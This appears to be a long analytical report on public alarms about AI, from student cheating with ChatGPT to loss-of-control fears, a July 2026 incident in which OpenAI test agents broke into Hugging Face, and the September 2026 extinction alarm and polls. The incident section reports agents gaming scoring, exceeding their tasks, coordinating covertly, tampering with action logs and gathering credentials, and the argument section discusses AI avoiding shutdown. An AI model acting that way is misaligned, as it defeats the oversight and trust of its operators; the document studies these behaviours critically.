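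Contractor and Reyes tested ordinary ChatGPT and found a benefit. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though that gap could be due to chance. Students in the AI group also broke the rules of the first test more often, which may account for about a fifth of their early advantage. Contractor and Reyes also calculate that, across 14 other studies, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, a respectable effect for an educational programme.

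How students used AI seemed to matter. Those who asked for explanations kept most of their gains, while those who had it write for them lost their advantage. But only about seven students relied on ChatGPT purely to do the work, and they chose to use it that way, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own.

The experiment also gave everyone the same 35 minutes, whereas students normally decide how long to work. Most used nearly all of it, so the time that AI saved on writing went into reading. Students at home can stop early instead.

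Rismanchian and colleagues found signs that many students cheat with AI. They studied 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, and compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving lines and points on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% among high school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle school students. Ten-year-olds showed no clear change.

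The researchers then looked at a university placement test that some students take under supervision and others take at home. Supervised students' odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% had answered correctly before, about 53% would do so afterwards. Among unsupervised students, the odds rose by 85%. A change in teaching or in the ability of new students would not easily explain why the two groups' results moved in opposite directions.

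This is strong evidence that students used AI in the unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that they also learned less. The supervised result is based on about 6,700 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The study and test records also covered different groups, so the researchers couldn't link an individual student's chatbot use to a failed test. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although it isn't obvious that the company gains from showing that students can bypass its product.

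The studies suggest that AI can help people who spend the time it saves on learning and harm those who use it to avoid the work. The average effect in an experiment therefore depends heavily on how much freedom the researchers give participants to avoid the work, and students doing homework have a great deal of that freedom.

### A short panic and a lasting problem

The early alarm fits the moral panic model's account of blame better than the other near-term scares do, because it had a folk devil, the student cheat, whom people accused of damaging honesty and fair competition. Unlike most folk devils, student cheats were very common, and surveys had found for years that most students cheated. Sarat (2026), in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*, also points out that the problem existed long before ChatGPT.

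Blame has since spread. Pope attributes cheating to heavy workloads, pressure to succeed and pointless assignments. Some students blame their universities for making exams harder, and universities that punish the misuse of AI also provide AI tools. This looks more like Beck's risk society, in which blame circulates, though it doesn't take his theory to explain why a teacher, a student and a software company each think that somebody else should fix the problem.

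Teachers and journalists raised the alarm first, and companies that sold detectors had an interest in keeping it going. But honest students complained too, and several told Stephenson and Armstrong that classmates were getting better marks for work they had not done. Knowing who raised the alarm therefore doesn't help much in judging whether it was justified.

The complaint about learning is easier to check than the one about cheating. A supervised test shows fairly directly what a student can do alone, while counts of cheating depend on admissions, definitions and imperfect software. Judged by the 2023 surveys, the fear that AI would make cheating far more common was exaggerated. The fear about learning is harder to call exaggerated, because the results vary so much with how students use AI.

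The bans came and went within months, as a panic would, but worry about assessment has lasted. In December 2025, 65% of British undergraduates said that assessment had changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier. FutureEd describes a newer concern, "cognitive surrender", or accepting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. It is therefore difficult to dismiss the whole subject as a panic. Even *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), which calls the fear of human extinction clearly exaggerated, accepts that, without safeguards, AI threatens the integrity of assessment.

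The panic about cheating and the later worry about learning are better understood as responses to the same real problem, which people noticed in 2022 but described badly. An essay written at home had always been weak evidence of what a student knew, because a parent or a paid writer could help. ChatGPT made that help free and available to everyone. Schools treated this as dishonesty, partly because they already had rules and punishments for it, so they bought detectors. Even a perfect detector would not have shown whether a student who used AI with permission had learned anything.

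The moral complaint had some merit, however. A student who used a chatbot in an unsupervised placement test may have got into a course ahead of someone who answered honestly. Supervised exams deal with that unfairness and also show what students have learned, which is probably why they have outlasted the bans. Essays were meant to test whether a student could research a subject for three weeks and write about it well, and exams are worse at testing that.

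## Loss of control over AI systems

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The worry starts from the fact that an AI system can score well on a test without having the qualities the test is meant to measure, just as a student can get a good mark for a chatbot's essay without having learned the material. Some researchers expect loss of control to end in human extinction, while others consider the idea science fiction.

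### From test scores to loss of control

The argument begins with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers do not write the resulting tendencies by hand, and no one can yet inspect a finished system and list them with confidence.

One objection is that scores are only part of the training. Language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they usually interpret a request much as a person would, and companies also train them on written principles. But a system can understand what people want and still not do it, just as a swindler can. Users' approval is also a kind of score, and training on it is one reason companion chatbots flatter people.

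In training, the highest score may go to behavior nobody wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly hitting the same targets without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. It looks like an ordinary bug, and developers can often fix it by changing the scoring. But OpenAI reports that the tricks have become more complex as models have improved, despite heavy investment in finding them. One agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, had to recreate a piece of software. It used a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. When developers don't notice such cheating, they can't correct it, and training reinforces it.

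A more capable system might go further to raise its score. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power or access, and harder to reach once someone has switched the system off. So a system could seek resources and avoid interruption even if nobody had given it those aims.

Critics reply that the loss-of-control argument treats a computer program as an ambitious person. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found that many defined AI by comparison with humans or by supposed inner states such as self-awareness. Few considered the infrastructure, companies and politics that AI systems depend on. That is a fair complaint about the papers, but the argument doesn't require AI to be self-aware, since even a chess program can capture its opponent's queen without wanting anything.

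The critics have a better point about how long such aims last. A system that pursues a high score during one task may have no aim once the task ends, but the worst scenarios require systems that keep working towards something for months or years. That persistence is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

Finally, loss of control requires oversight to fail. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out opposing views on this from two computer scientists. Yann LeCun argues that people will develop AI and countermeasures gradually, as they have with earlier technologies. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative systems much as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would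 require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake.

Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Nobody can guarantee it for a dam either, but we can still tell good dams from bad ones. LeCun's argument depends on early mistakes being small enough to learn from and far enough apart to leave time for repairs. Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor, could remove that time. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes, although AI companies are starting to pursue it.

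Even if every step is right, the argument establishes only that nobody would control the systems, which does not by itself mean human extinction. To kill everyone, the systems would also need the means to overcome human resistance and keep running afterwards, and aims incompatible with human survival.

### Warnings since 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a trivial goal. In one of his examples, a machine whose only goal is to settle a mathematical conjecture turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computers.

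Bostrom's machine was hypothetical, but many experts already took the general worry seriously. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The typical respondent gave even odds that machines would match people in most professions by the 2040s, and expected superintelligence within 30 years after that. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

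Governments began to pay attention in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the companies did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that called for treating the "risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of leading AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes the statement in full. Bareis and colleagues note that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September.

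Two years later the demands were much stronger. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued for an international halt to superintelligence development. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public supported developing it.

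Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers using present methods can't reliably choose a machine's goal at all, whereas Bostrom's example is a machine with a badly chosen goal. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food and so produced people who invented sweeteners with no calories. They argue that a superintelligent system with equally unforeseen tastes would use the Earth for its own purposes, and that people would die because it had no reason to keep them alive.

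The comparison with evolution makes it plausible that AI systems could develop aims their developers did not foresee. It gives much weaker support to the claim that everyone would die, because developers, unlike evolution, can test their designs before releasing them. The two sides disagree about whether these tests would catch the problem in time.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was more cautious. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it, but that they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

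In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow this research. All of these warnings came before a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September brought the subject to a much larger public.

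### How far experts disagree

People in the field often express their fear as "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some people mean only extinction while others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore fear different things.

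Surveys have a similar problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues estimated the chance of extinction or something like it. In 2024 a University College London team instead asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on 3,718 answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives an expert panel's predictions from May and June 2026.

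*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
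|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Chance of extinction or something similar | Median of 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| Karanam, 2024 | Greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years from AI with dangerous capabilities | Average of 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Median of 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

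The answers from 2023 and 2024 could be consistent, since a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about criminals using AI next year. Karanam's figures are good evidence that most researchers were mainly concerned about other things, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of them thought AI had more benefits than risks. But they answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would fear now.

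Some researchers reject the probability questions altogether. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a veteran AI researcher, objected that the 2023 survey looked at the subject from an existential-risk point of view. AI Impacts replies that it asked about such outcomes in four different ways and got similar results. This makes it less likely that one odd phrase produced the 5%, but people can answer consistently even when they have no good way of knowing the answer.

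The Delphi panel's 21.5% figure for "dangerous capabilities" also covers misuse by criminals and states, so it is not an estimate of loss of control alone. It is not an estimate of extinction either, because the panel's definition of catastrophe includes much smaller events. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but would count as catastrophic on the panel's financial measure because it caused more than $100 billion in damage.

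The estimate may also be too high. The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with sensible precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70%. They overlap a good deal, so the combined chance should be lower. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of any AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than about a quarter, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The ranking of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages.

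The treaty proposal claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims is a significant threat. Many experts take the threat seriously but disagree about its size. To find the source of such disagreements, Koçak and colleagues took interviews from a popular technology podcast and used language models to break each argument into premises. Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 26% for AI's effects on human relationships. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. A podcast's guests are hardly a fair sample of experts, but the pattern suggests why another impressive or alarming model seldom changes anyone's mind.

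Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this because of concerns about jobs or weapons, or because they think a 2% chance of disaster is reason enough.

### The Hugging Face incident

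In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry demanded details from OpenAI, which called the incident "unprecedented". OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. METR published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

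The tests measured how well agents could break into software, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. Within hours, the agents worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, so they looked for ways to make the cheating pass as honest work. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version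 of the scoring program did not check how the agents got their answers, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents' written reasoning also shows that some recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some false output, all of it small in scale. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scoring program.

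OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating had become more common and that training had rewarded it. The agents also gathered passwords and access that were useful for almost any plan, much as Bostrom predicted. These findings are unusually direct evidence for parts of the argument about loss of control, and the critics' complaint about science fiction is out of date for this behaviour. Bareis and colleagues could not have known about these findings because they searched for papers in September 2024.

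Oversight also failed, for the rather ordinary reason that people did not pass on a warning. A team inside OpenAI had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not know about it. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but the agents built another soon after testing resumed. Although the agents had also got past some technical barriers, the failure to pass on the warning supports the critics' view that studies of AI risk should pay more attention to organisations.

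The incident does not settle the question of lasting aims. The agents' written reasoning suggests they were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests a plan beyond that. The agents acted against their operators' intentions for weeks, but OpenAI was able to stop the tests and lock the main model away once it understood what was happening, on 19 and 20 July.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). That percentage is hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult the rest would be. Cotra argues more persuasively that future groups of agents could hide their actions better, so the next warning may be less clear. An optimist like LeCun could answer that the first serious failure harmed a few companies' computers and killed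 nobody, and that OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards, which is how gradual correction is supposed to work.

The investigation covered mainly one week, and left out both the earlier message boards and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The three investigators had too much material to read, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The basic facts are solid, since OpenAI published much the same account against its interest, but the finer judgements about motive are less certain.

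### How well Beck's theory fits

The worry about losing control of AI systems fits Beck's idea of the risk society more closely than any of the near-term scares do. Its most extreme harm would fall on everybody, and the source is the normal work of companies that compete, hire engineers and run tests. Beck wrote about institutions that produce hazards in the course of managing them. The danger in July 2026 is a strong example, because it came from a test meant to find out how dangerous the models were.

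Beck also thought that lay people would depend on experts who disagreed. In this case, the expert investigators themselves depended on AI to read what the AI agents had written. Ordinary citizens can't check any of this.

The fourth of the six questions is whether anyone can check the claim against present harm, and they can do so only partly. There are no past extinctions to count, but there is now a short record of smaller failures. Futrelle lists further break-ins by AI agents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI acknowledged over the summer, and others that outside researchers alleged. If companies report their failures, people can use such a record to judge whether control is getting better or worse, but not to calculate a probability of extinction. The alarm therefore has some basis, but whether it is proportionate remains unsettled.

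Most of the blame for the Hugging Face attack fell on OpenAI, but the general danger is often blamed on competition, which leaves no particular party responsible. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they turned to the government. The Delphi panel held AI developers and governing bodies most responsible, and considered users and the public most vulnerable. It ranked dangerous capabilities and competition between developers as the joint most severe risks. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, told MIT Sloan that laboratories and governments both have limited incentives to slow down or to invest enough in safety.

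The worry has lasted at least twelve years. For most of that time it was a specialist interest, and public attention rose with particular events, such as the release of ChatGPT. But unlike the crowd at Clacton, the researchers and organisations behind the warnings carried on between those events.

### What insurers have done

Beck argued that private insurance fails when nobody can estimate the odds or cap the damage. This claim is testable, and insurers have reason to assess risks carefully because they lose money when they misjudge one.

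Some insurers have behaved much as he would have expected. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said the industry could absorb a loss of about $400 million at one company, but not a single AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

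Insurance normally works because customers' losses are mostly independent, so premiums from many houses cover the one that burns down. But if thousands of businesses run the same model, one fault can affect them all on the same day. This resembles Beck's point about hazards without clear limits.

Other insurers, including underwriters at Lloyd's of London, have begun to sell AI cover. Since May 2025 the Lloyd's underwriters have offered it through a start-up called Armilla, for losses when a chatbot or other AI tool performs worse than expected. By October 2025 OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person who spoke to the *Financial Times* thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of the Delphi panel's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss.

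Insurers will cover AI failures that they can measure and cap, and some are pulling back from covering the rest. Insurance for nuclear power, one of Beck's main examples, is similarly limited. American reactor operators have carried private insurance since the 1950s, under a law that limits their liability. Beck was right that insurance would not cover the worst cases, but both technologies can still be insured.

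Insurers' exclusions for AI are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Insurers wrote these exclusions with more ordinary claims in mind, such as those over false statements by chatbots, and insurers also exclude war, which is a familiar hazard. No insurer could price human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### What Beck's theory misses

Ungar expected alarms in a risk society to come from the grassroots and to accuse the powerful. Many of the most prominent warnings about AI come instead from the powerful, including the heads of companies that build it, which would be strange in the chemical industry. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

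There are partial precedents for AI executives warning about their own technology. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb campaigned for international control of it, and in the 1970s biologists held back some of their own genetic experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Unlike those scientists, AI executives are raising billions from investors to continue the work they warn about. They may warn out of conviction, to get rules that bind competitors too, or, as some critics charge, as marketing.

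The employees' statement is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it asks for the means to slow down their own employers. The employees also know more than outsiders about what the newest systems can do. But people who doubt that AI will ever be very powerful are less likely to take jobs at these companies, so the employees' agreement that it will be is weaker evidence than it might seem from the 1,386 signatures.

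A bigger difference from Beck's examples is that the hazard adapted to attempts to contain it. Radiation and river pollution are by-products that cannot do this, but the agents in July 2026 looked for gaps in the barriers and tried new routes when OpenAI closed old ones. This behavior makes it tempting to cast the AI system as a folk devil. Futrelle compares the summer's incidents to finding cockroaches in an apartment, and "rogue AI" has long been a stock villain in films. Such language can hide the decisions of the people who trained the system and left the gaps open.

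An AI model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave better during the test, which makes test results harder to trust. Developers can check narrow claims about present systems, and this is the best answer to the charge that fears of losing control are pure speculation. If models become better at recognising tests, a test that finds no problem will be weaker evidence, and both sides of the debate will have less evidence to rely on.

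## The extinction alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and explained why in a long post on X. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). By the end of the month, dozens of members of Congress had demanded action, President Trump had called the fear a "hoax", and several pollsters had asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity.

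### A resignation and a number

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to the summary in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but raced anyway because they expected any rival who won to be less careful.

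Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He did not call the work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Several reports quoted a blunter line, that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. This is a claim about what AI researchers believe, and two of Coxon's former colleagues soon confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads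 another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried.

The two team leaders' statements are good evidence that the belief is sincere and not confined to junior researchers, but much weaker evidence that it is right. The two chose to speak, so they are not a representative sample of Anthropic's staff. A figure similar to Hubinger's had also been public for four years. Nolan compares his estimate with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, whose medians of 5% and 10% were the same as in 2023. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only ten years, while the survey set no deadline.

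By the next day the estimate was in headlines, including *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) and *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Maxwell also reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and was talking about a future without proper safeguards. Anyone who read only the headlines could easily have thought the danger came from the chatbots already on their phones.

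Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan thinks this time was different because people still working at Anthropic agreed in public. It also helped that AI agents had recently broken out of company tests and into Hugging Face, which provided a real example of systems acting against their operators. In the same week, two more safety researchers, who had left Google DeepMind and Anthropic for METR, told NBC about their fears. "There are no adults in the room," said one of them, Josh Engels.

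### Washington's response

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. The ideas Solender lists had little in common. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let a person turn off an AI system. Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for prudence because "we need AI to flourish".

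The word "panic" in Solender's headline fits the tone of these demands better than it fits what Congress did. The House had only four sitting days left before the November elections. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of a broader effort. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

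The News International probably gives Coxon too much credit when it says the resignation brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill, after a decade of hearings had failed to. The alarm made politicians keener to talk about proposals that mostly existed already. According to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026), the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had said in July that a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks". Six House members had proposed compulsory security audits that month. California's governor signed the first state law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, and legislators had almost certainly begun work on it before the alarm.

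The companies' reaction was mixed. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the firm was open to slowing development, and OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety rules. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. He also issued an executive order that day directing federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord's title does not mean that he had come to share Coxon's fear.

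But his tone softened. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

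The September alarm may have contributed to this change, but Trump had other reasons to make it. In an Associated Press poll published on 8 October, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), who report the poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also describe data centres as an issue in major races that autumn.

### What the polls asked

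Two polls from before the alarm provide a baseline. Android Central reports on a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. For September, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives the main result of a Politico poll, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a national survey of adults.

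| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Whether "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| *The Argument* | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | Mid-September 2026 | The odds of AI leading to human extinction | 63% saw a risk |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

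Differences between the questions probably explain most of the apparent change in fear across these four figures, which fall by half in eight months and then nearly triple by the end of September. It is easier to agree that something could "potentially threaten" survival than that it "will destroy" humanity, and people can be concerned about an event they consider unlikely, as most buyers of fire insurance are. In addition, *The Argument* polled registered voters, who differ from the adult population as a whole.

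Wording mattered in Britain too. On 10 September YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably choose either answer. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry grew after that week's warnings, but worry about AI's impact includes concern about jobs and privacy as well as extinction.

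Journalists then added their own interpretations. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented Politico's 63% as people who feared the end of humanity, and Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which seems to describe the same poll, says that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk", which a person can see without being terrified.

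Jain's June poll gives a good reason to doubt the word "terrified". Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI that high. More than nine in ten of those who expected AI to end humanity thought at least two other issues mattered more. Some may have felt that voting could not affect the outcome, but others had probably just answered a question they seldom thought about. The September polls would have been far more informative if they had repeated the question about priorities.

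### Liberals and conservatives

The best comparison over time comes from YouGov, which asked about AI causing the end of humanity in both 2023 and September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Two readings three years apart can't show when liberals' views changed, so we can't credit Coxon with the whole 19-point rise. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their shift alone would have raised the national figure by only about five points.

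An extinction would kill liberals and conservatives alike, so their different levels of concern probably reflect politics more than the danger itself. In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried. By 2026 a Republican president opposed slowing AI down, which gave liberals a reason to distrust the industry and conservatives a reason not to criticise it. The parties had also moved apart before Coxon resigned. In an earlier YouGov survey about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which surveyed people between 18 and 21 September, found a wider gap on a different question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

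The parties agreed much more about what the government should do. About eight in ten adults in the Associated Press poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a poll from 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

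### Did the fear fade?

Of the features of a moral panic, volatility should be the easiest to test here, because the alarm began on a known date. But the test requires answers to the same question from before the alarm, during it and some months later, and none of these polls has all three. The latest question, from YouGov on 5 November, was about AI's effects on society, which is too broad to show whether fear of extinction had subsided.

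Quinnipiac's polls provide the one clean comparison from before and after Coxon's resignation. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and at the end of September 53% did. The question is about daily life, so fear of extinction could have risen without changing the answers. But if the alarm had turned people against AI in general, this figure should have gone up. Opinion had also been shifting before September. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI during 2026 after two years of improving attitudes.

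Politicians and companies stayed interested for longer than a few weeks. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The White House was still setting deadlines in December. We can't tell from this whether the people who answered the September polls were still worried.

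### Panic, Covid or marketing?

Commentators disagreed about the alarm. Josh Hammer, a conservative columnist, called it a "moral panic", and the political writer Michael Lind compared it with Covid. The science writer Philip Ball accused the AI industry of imposing the story of extinction on everyone else. Futrelle, by contrast, thought denying the risk had become untenable.

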